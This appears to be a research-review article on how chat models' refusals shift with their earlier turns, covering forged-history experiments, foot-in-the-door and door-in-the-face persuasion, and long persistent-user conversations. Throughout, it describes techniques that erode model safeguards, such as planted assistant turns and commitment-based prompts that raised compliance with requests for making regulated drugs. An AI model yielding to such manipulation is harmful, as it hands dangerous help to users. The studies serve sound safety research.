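# Do language models read their own earlier turns as evidence of what they are willing to do?

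## What does it mean for a refusal to depend on the model's own earlier turns?

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to hold a conversation, such as Anthropic's Claude or the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers also train these models to refuse requests that look harmful. A chat model writes every reply with the whole conversation as its input, including its own past answers, so a refusal can depend on more than the current request. Researchers have found that the same request can get a different answer depending on whether the model appears to have agreed or declined a moment earlier, but they disagree about why. The model may treat its past answers as evidence of what it is willing to do, or there may be a simpler explanation.

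### From transcript to reply

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for each possible next one; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The model's weights, the numbers that training set, do not change while it talks. So whatever influence the first nine exchanges have on the tenth reply has to come through the text that the model receives at that point. (Products with a "memory" feature typically work by adding stored notes to that text.)

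*Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, calls this arrangement "stateless", meaning that the developer sends the full history with each request. To continue a conversation, Anthropic tells developers to add the model's last reply to the history, unchanged, as an assistant message. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a few minutes, but the model still depends on the transcript.

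Each message in the transcript is a turn, and each turn has a role: user, assistant (the model) or system (standing instructions, usually from the developer). Before the model receives the turns, software called a chat template joins them into one long string, with markers to show where they begin and end. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows how the format differs between two chat models built on the same base model. One template puts the speaker's role in front of every turn. The other brackets only the user's messages, so an assistant turn is whatever follows a closing bracket. Many templates then add a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues the string from there.

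Nothing in the input text proves who wrote an assistant turn, because a developer can put the assistant role marker on any text. Anthropic's guide expressly allows assistant messages that Claude never produced. Developers usually give a chat model the full transcript, but they can leave out its old answers. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced past assistant replies with a placeholder in real conversations and found only a modest loss of quality.

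### How developers train and test refusal

The simplest way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The developer mixes ordinary requests and helpful answers with harmful requests and refusals, then adjusts the weights to make each example reply more probable given its request. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts. The training objective in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) is a weighted sum, α times the error on harmful requests plus (1 − α) times the error on benign ones. A larger α makes the model more cautious but somewhat less helpful.

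Other methods learn from comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank replies, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the chat model is trained to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimization, which *RISA* (2026) places in the same lineage, skips the second model and learns directly from the comparisons. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three open models and found that the choice of method, as well as the data, changed how the models computed a refusal internally.

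Whatever the method, the usual training example is one request and one reply. Even *TRACE* (2026), a method for making models safer in long conversations, trains on 400 single requests, each with a preferred refusal and a rejected reply. *TRACE* explicitly assumes that the effect of this training carries over to whole conversations. Such training rewards the model for refusing a request that opens a conversation. It never presents the same request both after the model has complied earlier and after it has refused, so it cannot penalise a difference between the two answers. Commercial developers may well train on dialogues too, but *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) describes short, single-prompt examples as the norm.

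Most tests have also used single requests, because these are cheap to run, need no simulated user and yield a percentage that can be compared across models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety report that accompanies the release) gives a rate of 97.99% harmless replies to single risky requests about disordered eating. For longer conversations on the same subject, it offers a qualitative review by Anthropic's policy experts. They thought Opus 4.8 was less likely than its predecessor to reverse a refusal after the user pushed back, which is close to the subject of this report, but they gave no figure.

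This is changing, partly because good single-turn scores have turned out to be a weaker sign of safety than they seemed. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), text-and-image models trained for safety on single-turn data did well on isolated prompts but much worse in dialogues. Anthropic now gives separate single-turn and multi-turn results for Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 on difficult conversations modelled on real use because its older tests had become too easy. But each conversation in these tests still has only one history, so when the last reply is bad, the score cannot show which part of the conversation was responsible.

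### One request, three histories

Suppose a user asks for a mock resignation letter in a colleague's name, as an April Fools' joke. The request is harmless but near the limit of what a model will do. Some models will write the letter, but others may refuse because of the impersonation.

The same model can receive an identically worded request in three contexts. The request can be the only message in the conversation, which makes it a direct request. It can come after the user has asked for a joke out-of-office reply in the same colleague's name and the assistant has written one. Or it can come after the user has made that earlier request in the same words and the assistant has declined. If the chance of getting the letter differs depending on whether the assistant wrote the joke reply or declined, the refusal is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the conversation leading up to the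 request as well as on the request itself.

The earlier assistant turn that accepts or refuses is a precedent. The precedent gap for a request q is

P(comply | accepting history, q) − P(comply | refusing history, q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes the letter in 80 of 100 attempts after a yes and in 55 of 100 after a no, a gap of 25 percentage points. If it complies in 70 of 100 attempts when the user asks directly, the yes has added 10 points and the no has taken away 15. A good experiment includes the direct request because the gap alone would not show that split.

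The direct request also reveals effects that cancel when the two histories are compared only with each other. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models tested complied less with a request after answering a harmless question. If both histories lowered compliance by the same amount, the gap between them would not change.

A refusal is history-independent if it stays the same when we change only whether the model accepted or refused earlier requests. If the user admits to wanting the colleague fired and the model then declines to write the letter, it is reacting to what the user revealed, so its refusal can still be history-independent. The gap must be zero for each request, not just on average, because an earlier yes could make refusal less likely on some requests and more likely on others.

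Measuring this dependence takes repeated runs, because models normally pick tokens partly at random and their replies vary even at the setting meant to remove the randomness. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated 60 of their experimental edits at that setting, and only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

Measuring refusal also requires deciding what counts as compliance. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sort outcomes into refusal, bounded assistance (useful help that withholds the operational core), full compliance, and provider blocks, where no reply from the model arrives. Their compliance rate counts only full compliance, so a change from full compliance to bounded assistance lowers the rate as much as a change to refusal.

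### What else changes in a real conversation

In ordinary use, a model's earlier answers always vary together with other parts of the conversation. As those answers accumulate in the transcript, the user also reveals more, perhaps that the colleague is in on the joke or that there is a grudge. The user may also press the model by asking again or complaining about a refusal. The context gets longer too, which can affect the model's output whatever the added text contains.

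The experiment by Salmani and Lewis shows how hard it is to separate these four factors afterwards. They gave three open models a harmful request and had a second copy of the same model play a persistent user. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. By the 101st message, the figure had fallen to between 15% and 44%, depending on the model and the request. The user's messages became milder over long stretches while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that something in the accumulated history contributed to the decline, possibly the assistant's own concessions. They also note that a message that a classifier labels safe can still serve a harmful aim indirectly. Every conversation was also getting longer. Any of the four factors could have produced the decline, alone or with the others.

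Testing whether a refusal depends on the model's own earlier turns requires comparing transcripts that match in everything except those turns. If the user's words also differed, the model might reasonably change its answer in response to the new information. Li and colleagues made such comparisons for ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. They replayed the user's messages from finished conversations word for word and replaced the assistant's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged". Because this also shortened the transcript, they ran another version that repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On the 264 conversations where they compared the two versions, final scores rose by almost the same amount (0.069 and 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the shorter transcript does not explain the gain. One limitation of this method is that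 the user's messages stay fixed, whereas a real person who received "Acknowledged" instead of an answer would have typed something else next.

### Why researchers forge the history

Comparing real conversations where the model accepted an early request with ones where it refused is not enough to show that the early answer affected later ones. A model that agreed to the out-of-office reply is probably a model that tolerates office pranks, and it would have agreed to the letter anyway. The two answers share a cause, so they would be correlated even if the first had no influence on the second. Real conversations also provide almost no accepting turns to study when the model nearly always refuses a request.

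Forged histories avoid both problems. The experimenter writes the earlier assistant turns and presents them to the model as its own, so the experimenter, not the model's disposition, determines which precedent comes first. Yang and colleagues used this design on cybersecurity questions. The user asks a question, the assistant accepts or refuses, the user repeats the question and gets the same answer, and then the user asks a third time. The model under test writes only the reply to this last message. Across 50 ambiguous questions and eight models, the gap was about 23 percentage points.

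The design has fewer confounds than a live conversation, but it still has some. The user's words are the same in both versions, but asking a third time after two refusals is persistent, while asking again after two full answers is merely odd. The pressure on the model, which the experiment was supposed to hold constant, therefore still differs somewhat. An accepting turn also gives the model material that it can reuse, which a refusing turn does not. Yang and colleagues addressed this second problem with a smaller test in which the assistant had accepted an unrelated request about resetting a password, and compliance was still well above the level after a refusal.

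A forged turn is not on-policy, meaning that the model did not generate it, and some models can tell. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes recognise planted answers when asked, and that they often drift back to their usual position without mentioning the forgery. A small gap in a forged experiment could therefore mean that the model's refusals don't depend on its past answers, or only that the model did not take this particular answer as its own. The experiment can also overstate the dependence if the experimenter writes a more emphatic yes than the model ever would. And since the experimenter chooses the histories, the result doesn't show how often such precedents arise in normal use.

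Researchers can avoid the authorship problem by letting the model write its own earlier turns. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the conversations opened with large requests that the models turned down on their own, and Claude Opus 5 refused a little over 80% of them. This design gives researchers less control, because they can't make the model accept the same openings on demand. Neither design is enough alone, and a result is more trustworthy if it appears under both.

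### Two claims in one question

The question of whether models read their earlier turns as evidence of what they are willing to do involves two claims. The first is the causal claim that changing a past answer, with everything else fixed, changes the next one. A precedent gap in a well-controlled experiment establishes this. The second is that the next answer changes because the past answer works as evidence about the model's own policy, its general rule for which requests to accept. A yes in the transcript would then raise the model's estimate of its own willingness, and the higher estimate would produce the next yes.

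The causal claim can be true even if the evidential one is false. A third agreeable answer may be likely in any transcript that already contains two, whoever wrote them. Or an earlier refusal may state a rule, such as that the assistant does not write in real people's names, and the model may then apply that rule to the resignation letter as it would apply an instruction from anyone else. Both routes produce a precedent gap without requiring the model to draw a conclusion about itself.

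A larger gap would not settle the question, because the rival explanations also predict gaps. A better test keeps the wording of the turn in which the model agreed but attributes it to someone else, for instance by having the user paste it in as another assistant's answer. If the model's next reply shifts just as much, it made no difference that the earlier turn was the model's own. If the reply shifts less, that gives some support to the claim that the model reads its own turns as evidence of what it is willing to do, although a model might also give more weight to text in the assistant's position merely because training taught it to continue from there.

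## How much does an earlier yes or no change the next answer?

The causal claim is easier to test than the evidential one, because it only requires counting answers under different histories. Yang and colleagues did this most directly in their cybersecurity experiment, where they placed two forged replies before a repeat of the same question. The gap between histories averaged about 23 points across eight models, but the models differed a lot, and one moved in the opposite direction.

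### Fifty ambiguous questions

Yang and colleagues took their questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. Three cybersecurity experts reviewed 300 candidates and kept the 150 on which all three agreed. Fifty are benign, and fifty are high-risk because a full answer could directly help someone break into a system or steal credentials. The other fifty are ambiguous, either because the technique has both legitimate and harmful uses or because the asker doesn't make clear whether they have permission. Eight models first answered all 150 as direct requests. The researchers then paired the benign questions only with a refusing history and the high-risk questions only with an accepting history. They paired the ambiguous questions with both, so only those questions yield a precedent gap.

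Testing eight models on 50 questions gave 400 model-question pairs. The models complied fully in 301 pairs (75.3%) when the user asked directly, in 231 (57.8%) after two refusals and in 324 (81.0%) after two acceptances. The gap between the refusing and accepting histories is 23.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.0 to 29.75. When the history changed from refusing to accepting, 106 pairs switched to full compliance and 13 switched away from it.

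Flat refusals were uncommon under every history. They rose from 9 with the direct request to 35 after a refusing history, while cases of bounded assistance rose from 76 to 128. So a user who had been refused twice was more likely to get a vaguer answer the third time than another refusal. Provider blocks were too rare to matter much (14, 6 and 12 cases for the direct, refusing and accepting conditions), and the gap is still 21.75 points under the least favourable assumption about them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight models, sorted the replies into categories. The experts checked 200 of its labels and, after discussion, confirmed them all.

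The table shows the share of the 50 ambiguous questions that each model fully complied with, calculated from Yang and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Direct request | After two refusals | After two acceptances | Precedent gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 74% | 96% | +22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 78% | 70% | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 48% | 70% | +22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 42% | 58% | +16 |
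| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 40% | 72% | +32 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66% | 50% | 88% | +38 |
| GLM-5 | 76% | 38% | 94% | +56 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 96% | 92% | 100% | +8 |

All eight models complied less after two refusals than when asked directly. Seven complied more after two acceptances, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 94% to 70%. Each model answered each question once per condition, so one question is worth two points. Sonnet's gap of −8 is therefore four questions and could be chance. Its drop from the direct request is twelve questions, which is less likely to be chance. Sonnet may treat it as suspicious when a user asks a third time for something they have already received twice, but the experiment can't confirm this.

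### Is a no stronger than a yes?

Averaged over the eight models, two refusals lowered compliance by 17.5 percentage points, while two acceptances raised it by only 5.75. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal has the stronger effect. But compliance started at 75.3%, so it could fall by about 75 points but rise by fewer than 25, and equally strong influences could produce unequal changes.

Log-odds get around this. The odds of compliance are the number of compliant answers divided by the number of all other answers, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

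log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, so an effect of a given strength counts the same at 50% as at 95%. Yang and colleagues report only percentages; the log-odds here were calculated for this reference from their counts.

- Direct request: ln(301/99) = 1.11
- After two refusals: ln(231/169) = 0.31, a shift of −0.80
- After two acceptances: ln(324/76) = 1.45, a shift of +0.34

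The refusals still had more than twice the effect of the acceptances. If the acceptances had shifted the log-odds by +0.80, the models would have complied in about 348 of the 400 pairs, but they complied in only 324. Compliance could have risen further, so the ceiling does not explain the asymmetry.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for a fair amount of this gap, though. Without it, the shifts are much closer in size, at −0.78 after refusals and +0.58 after acceptances. GPT-5.6 Terra complied with half of the questions when asked directly, with four fewer after refusals, and with four more after acceptances. For MiniMax M2.5, acceptances had the larger effect. It is therefore safer to say that refusals had the larger effect on average in these models than that a no generally outweighs a yes.

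Compliance also fell after refusals in the repeat runs, but it did not always rise after acceptances. In one run, five models answered 20 of the questions three times under each condition. They complied in 93.0% of cases when asked directly, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after acceptances. In another, all eight models answered ten questions in each of three rounds, and the gap was between 17.5 and 20 points every time. Acceptances raised compliance above the direct rate in all three rounds, and in two of them by exactly as much as refusals lowered it.

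### What the earlier yes was about

In the main experiment, an accepting history contains two full answers that the model could copy. Yang and colleagues checked for this with a password-reset test, which used 20 of the ambiguous questions and assistant turns of matched length. Out of 160 answers, the eight models gave 67 fully compliant ones after refusals, 108 after the unrelated acceptance and 123 after the assistant had accepted the same question. So 25.6 of the 35 points between refusal and acceptance of the same question remained when the earlier answer contained nothing useful to copy.

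This test compares the three histories with one another and not with the direct request, so it can't show that any yes makes a model more willing. The password exchange may have raised compliance, or it may only have lowered it less than a refusal did. The second explanation is plausible because a harmless answered question lowered compliance on all nine models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Some of the 25.6 points may also come from the user's persistence, since the security question comes up for the first time after the password exchange and for the third time after the refusals.

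An earlier refusal could push models toward declining benign questions as strongly as ambiguous ones and still change few answers, because the models are so likely to comply with benign questions to begin with. After two refusals, they still complied fully in 397 of 400 benign cases, and Yang and colleagues infer that the suppression does not extend uniformly to benign tasks. This is good news for users, since a mistaken refusal does not seem to make a model unhelpful about obviously acceptable things, but it is weaker evidence that the models ignored the refusals. In the half of the benign set for which a direct count is available, they complied in 199 of 200 cases. Lowering the log-odds of compliance by 0.80, the drop found for ambiguous questions, gives an expected result of about 396 out of 400, close to the 397 observed.

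### Helpful turns that made models more cautious

If earlier acceptance alone raised compliance, a long run of cooperative answers should raise it further. Yang and colleagues also built dialogues in which the assistant first explains the subject of a task, then assesses whether the task is feasible, and then supplies a limited demonstration. The user then asks for another version. In the neutral condition, the user says that someone has reviewed the demonstration, and in the failure condition, the user says that it did not work.

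The eight models complied less often after either dialogue than when asked directly. On 75 questions, 25 from each risk category, they complied fully in 445 of 600 cases (74.2%) when asked directly, 343 (57.2%) after the neutral dialogue and 362 (60.3%) after the failure dialogue. Even on benign questions, full compliance fell from 199 of 200 cases to 180 after the neutral dialogue. In a repeat with five models, compliance fell much more, from 78.0% to 39.0% after the neutral dialogue, and it was lower still after the failure dialogue, whereas in the first run it had been slightly higher. It is therefore unsettled how compliance changes when the dialogue reports that the demonstration failed.

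Three models account for the decline. In the neutral condition, compliant answers out of 75 fell from 72 to 37 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 67 to 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 46 to 15 for MiniMax M2.5. The other five models hardly changed, except that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra appeared to comply more often. That apparent increase comes from the provider's filter, which blocked 19 of Sol's direct requests and 10 of Terra's but none of the dialogues. Among the replies the models wrote, Sol's compliance rate was 79% with or without the dialogue, and Terra's was 60% when asked directly and 61% after the dialogue.

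These dialogues show that a cooperative history can be followed by more refusals, but they don't measure a precedent gap. They have no matching version in which the assistant refuses, and their final message asks for another version, whereas the direct request is the original question. One explanation for the extra refusals is that working through a task in stages makes its purpose easier to see. Yang and colleagues searched the answers for phrases that refer back to the conversation and found them in 57 of the 105 replies that had changed from compliance to refusal, but in only 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant. They devised the search after seeing the results and did not validate it, and a model can mention the history without having acted on it. Still, the pattern fits a model that responds to the conversation as a whole, which it could do without using its earlier answers as evidence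 of what it is willing to do.

### The foot in the door

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of an earlier yes. The study turns seven principles of persuasion from the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, into prompts. One principle is commitment, the idea that people who have taken a position try to act consistently with it. The study tests it with the foot-in-the-door technique, getting agreement to a small request before making a larger one.

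The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. Every conversation ended with a request for help in making one of six regulated substances. The 126,000 conversations covered every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt versions, with 500 conversations per combination. Across all seven principles, the persuasive versions raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The commitment principle raised it from 47% to 83%.

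Those 36 points compare an accepting history with a direct request. In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control contains only the final request. In the other condition, the user first asks an easier question of the same kind, and the model answers it before the user makes the final request. The assistant doesn't refuse in either condition, so the corresponding figure in the cybersecurity experiment is the 5.75-point rise, not the 23-point gap.

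The earlier yes also appears to have come from the model rather than a script, which removes the worry about forged turns, but the reported details are limited. In the 2025 pilot study described below, the researchers sampled the first reply once and reused it in every conversation for two other principles, but they do not list commitment as one of these. In their summary of the 2026 study, the model complies with the easier request, but they do not say whether it generated a new reply each time.

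The rise was much larger than in the cybersecurity experiment, perhaps partly because of how replies were scored. A judge model graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes the overall percentages as compliance "in some capacity". A reply that named ingredients but withheld the quantities would then count as compliance, whereas Yang and colleagues would class it as bounded assistance. The choice of requests also matters. Meincke and colleagues picked substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied in a trial run, so the rate had plenty of room to move.

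The conditions also differ in ways other than the earlier yes, and any of these differences could raise compliance. When the model has already answered an easier question of the same kind, the conversation is longer and contains relevant technical material. The user has also established a topic, so the final request may look like the next in a series of chemistry questions. A condition in which the user asks the same easier question and the assistant declines would have kept the user's words constant and shown how much depends on the assistant's answer.

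Changes in wording that weren't meant to persuade also affected compliance. Meincke and colleagues wrote a separate control prompt for each principle, and compliance with these controls ranged from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances were the same. That 38-point spread is slightly larger than the effect of commitment. The commitment effect still holds, because the commitment condition keeps the final request word for word. But the spread shows that these models are close enough to either complying or refusing that many small changes can switch their answer to these requests.

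### What the pilot adds

The 2026 study grew out of a pilot on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model without a reasoning step. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug, with 1,000 conversations in each condition. The model complied with a direct request for the insult 18.8% of the time, but it complied every time after it had called the user something milder. For the drug request, the rate rose from 0.7% to 100%.

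These are probably the most striking numbers in the literature on this question, but it is easy to read too much into them. The drug request that succeeded 0.7% of the time as a bare question succeeded 99.9% of the time in the control prompt for a different principle, which had some friendly remarks from the user and no earlier assistant turn. So for this model and this request, a change of phrasing could raise the success rate almost as much as an earlier yes did. This objection applies less to the insult result, because most of its control wordings produced low rates, though one reached 90.4%.

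Commitment remained the most reliable of the seven principles with other insults and other drugs. The overall effect of persuasion shrank in stronger models. In Meincke and colleagues' pilot on the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%, compared with a rise from 33.3% to 72.0% in GPT-4o mini. The pilot figures exclude 22 of the 49 comparisons, where the rates were stuck at the top or bottom of the range. The 16-point rise in the three reasoning models lies between these two results, though the requests and scoring were also different.

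Commitment may have held up because it does not look like a persuasion tactic. Dolan quotes two of the researchers, Meincke and Shapiro, as saying that newer models "rebel" when they detect such a tactic, and that compliance then plummets. Asking one chemistry question and then another is less conspicuous than flattering the model or inventing a deadline, because ordinary users ask series of questions all the time.

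### An extra turn can matter by itself

Comparing an accepting history with a direct request is also difficult because the accepting history contains an additional exchange. An experiment on a different kind of decision shows that an extra exchange alone can change the outcome. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models act as reviewers who approve or deny requests such as refunds and insurance claims. The models had written criteria and a sheet of verified facts, and the researchers marked each customer message as the customer's own words, not a verified fact. Each of the 130 requests lacked one required item, such as a receipt, so the correct decision was always to deny.

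The customer then claimed to have the missing item. In one version, the claim was part of the original request. In the other, it came in a separate message after a scripted assistant turn that said only "Noted," which neither accepts nor refuses anything. The models still approved the separate message more often in six of seven settings (a setting is a model with reasoning on or off), by as much as 43.0 points. The result is firmer in some settings than in others. A replication found the gap in four settings, and it remained in three when Yao and colleagues gave both versions of the claim the same label, rather than calling one a reply and the other an additional note.

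They also sent the claim after a real denial. Approval rates in all seven settings were 14 to 49 points higher than when the same words came with a fresh request. In the cybersecurity result, by contrast, a refusal made later compliance less likely. The difference is that the customer's second message added a new, false statement that would have satisfied the criteria if true. When the customer only asked politely for reconsideration or appealed to the reviewer's sympathy, approvals stayed at 1.9% or below. A past denial seems to be fairly stable when the user simply repeats the request, and much less so when the user gives a reason to revise it.

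In the persuasion studies, some unknown part of the 36 points may therefore come from having any earlier exchange at all. It is unclear whether to correct that figure up or down, because an extra turn raised approvals in most of these settings but lowered compliance in the door-in-the-face experiment. The 23-point gap in the cybersecurity experiment does not have this problem, because the accepting and refusing histories there have the same number of turns.

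### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

The histories discussed so far are all short. Salmani and Lewis followed conversations to the 101st message, by which point the assistant has replied 51 times. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B with two harmful requests, one about specialised medical advice and one about weapons. The share of safe replies fell by 56 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model and the request. This drop is harder to attribute to the assistant's own turns than the gap in the cybersecurity experiment.

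Salmani and Lewis ran a separate set of short conversations in which both sides produced two alternative messages at every step, so that the researchers could score every branch up to the 11th message. By then the assistant had replied six times, and its share of safe replies had already fallen to between 38% and 61%. In a comparison of the two experiments, between two thirds and three quarters of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply for every model and request, and the remaining 45 replies added comparatively little. Length alone is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, unless the first few messages matter far more than the later ones.

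Nearly all of these conversations began with a safe reply, probably a refusal in most cases, but they did not stay safe. If the early refusals made later ones more likely, the effect was too weak to withstand a user who kept trying new approaches. In the cybersecurity experiment, the user only repeated the same question. Refusals may persist when a request is repeated but not when it is reworded, or a single lapse may be enough to undo them. The published rates can't separate these possibilities because they are averages at each depth and do not show what a model did immediately after its own first lapse.

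The user's disclosures, the pressure, the length and the assistant's answers all change together. The simulated user also writes each message in response to the assistant's last reply, so a concession by the assistant changes what the user asks next. The conversation could therefore deteriorate even if the concession had no direct influence on the model. The scoring may also drift, because a single automatic classifier judged every reply, and Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly hostile conversation could influence its judgments when it reads the whole transcript. To isolate the effect of the assistant's answers, one could take a conversation that had gone wrong, replace the concessions with refusals, keep the user's messages the same and regenerate the next reply.

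Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made roughly this kind of controlled change in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They altered the dialogue history while keeping the final request fixed, and found that models' safety behaviour shifted.

### Size, direction and differences between models

The causal claim is true for at least some current models and some requests. With the user's words held constant, two forged replies changed full compliance by about 23 points on average, and the gap appeared in every repeat. That figure is specific to questions that three experts chose because the right answer was debatable. The same refusals had little effect on benign questions, which the models were nowhere near declining.

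The direction of a refusal's effect is easier to predict than that of an acceptance. When the user repeats an unchanged request, earlier refusals make models less forthcoming, as they did for all eight models in the cybersecurity experiment. The effect of an acceptance depends heavily on what the assistant accepted and what the user asks for next. Relative to a direct request, acceptances shifted the log-odds by +0.34 for the repeated security questions and by about +1.71 for the easier chemistry question (calculated here from the rates of 47% and 83%), while the staged dialogues lowered compliance. The larger number comes from the persuasion study, which also changed the user's messages, so it is not a better estimate of the effect of an acceptance alone.

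The models differ more than the averages suggest. Gaps on the same 50 questions ranged from −8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +56 for GLM-5. Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of +22, so knowing a model's developer doesn't reliably predict its gap. The finding about refusals also doesn't hold for every kind of follow-up. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that when the user responds to a refusal by asking for something smaller, some models become more willing than they would have been without the refusal, and others become less willing.

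## Why does a refusal sometimes make a smaller request succeed?

A model that has just refused a request tends to be less forthcoming when the user repeats it unchanged, as Yang and colleagues found with forged refusals. But if the user responds to the refusal by asking for less, several models agree more often than if the user had made the smaller request at the start. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model reads its past refusals as evidence of its own unwillingness, unless they are evidence of something narrower than its willingness in general.

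### The technique in people

Social psychologists call this sequence door-in-the-face. Robert Cialdini and colleagues described it in 1975 after an experiment with 72 students at Arizona State University. Helpers asked some students to look after young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. They asked others to volunteer regularly at a juvenile detention centre for two years and, after they refused, asked them about the zoo trip. Of the students asked only about the zoo, 16.7% agreed, compared with 50.0% of those who had first refused the larger request.

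Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the 1975 experiment and found similar rates of agreement. Genschow writes in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that the helpers made the same requests to 410 people at the University of Cologne. People who had first heard a different small request were less likely to agree to the trip than people who had turned down the large one, so hearing two requests in a row is not enough to produce the effect.

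Cialdini attributed the effect to reciprocity. Someone who moves from a large request to a smaller one appears to be making a concession, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. The replication supports this, but psychologists have also proposed guilt, a sense of social responsibility, and a contrast effect in which the second request looks small beside the first. The technique's effect is usually modest. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) pooled 89 comparisons and found a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and getting a yes, and a correlation of 0.08 across 53 comparisons for people doing what was asked.

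### Four routes to the same request

Til Jordan tried the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The small request asks for one unfavourable opinion about a type of institution, for example which advertising agency is the most complacent about its known problems. The larger version asks the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and add that anyone who disagrees is a fool or brainwashed. Every conversation ends with the small request, in the same words, and only the opening differs:

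- In the direct condition, there is no opening.
- In the door-in-the-face condition, the user opens with the larger version, and the model's own reply stays in the transcript.
- In the harmless-question condition, the user opens with a factual question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer, and the model answers it.
- In the unrelated-refusal condition, the user opens with the larger version of a request about some other type of institution.

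There were 60 such requests, covering 35 types of institution, and each model received each one ten times per condition. Two judge models, neither from the tested model's company, labelled every final reply without seeing the earlier turns. A reply counted as compliance only if both judges labelled it that way. Jordan also labelled 100 responses by hand and matched the judges on 91% of those where both judges gave the same label.

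All 60 requests follow one template, and language models wrote most of them, so the results may not extend beyond requests for unflattering opinions. Jordan kept a request only if Claude Opus 5 had refused the small version at least once in four attempts. This could have produced an artificial rise, because requests chosen because they were refused tend to succeed more often the next time. Jordan avoided this by measuring the direct rate again after the selection.

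### Opposite results on the same requests

The table shows how often each model complied with the small request. The figures for unrelated refusals come from a second set of conversations, in which Jordan also reran the direct and door-in-the-face conditions. The rates from those reruns were within 2.1 points of the ones in the table.

| Model | Direct request | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After the larger version |
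|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
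| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly. When the larger version of a request came first, Opus 5 complied more than twice as often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped complying. On 29 of the 60 requests, Opus 5 became more willing and Gemini 3.1 Pro less willing, and the reverse never happened. Compliance also rose for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but fell by about 16 points each for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be chance.

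Jordan concludes that the models split by company and model family rather than by capability. But Haiku 4.5 is an exception among Anthropic's models, and nobody outside these companies knows what in the training produces the difference. The companies can update eight of the nine models without changing their names, so the figures describe the models as they were in August 2026.

The result for Opus 5 also needs a correction. The judges marked the larger request as declined in about 82% of conversations, but that label includes partial answers, and Opus 5 cleanly refused in only 57.5%. It granted the small request in 42.3% of the conversations with a clean refusal and in 97% or more of the others. Much of its overall 65.8% rate of granting the small request therefore comes from conversations in which it had already given part or all of the ranking, so its agreement there is unsurprising.

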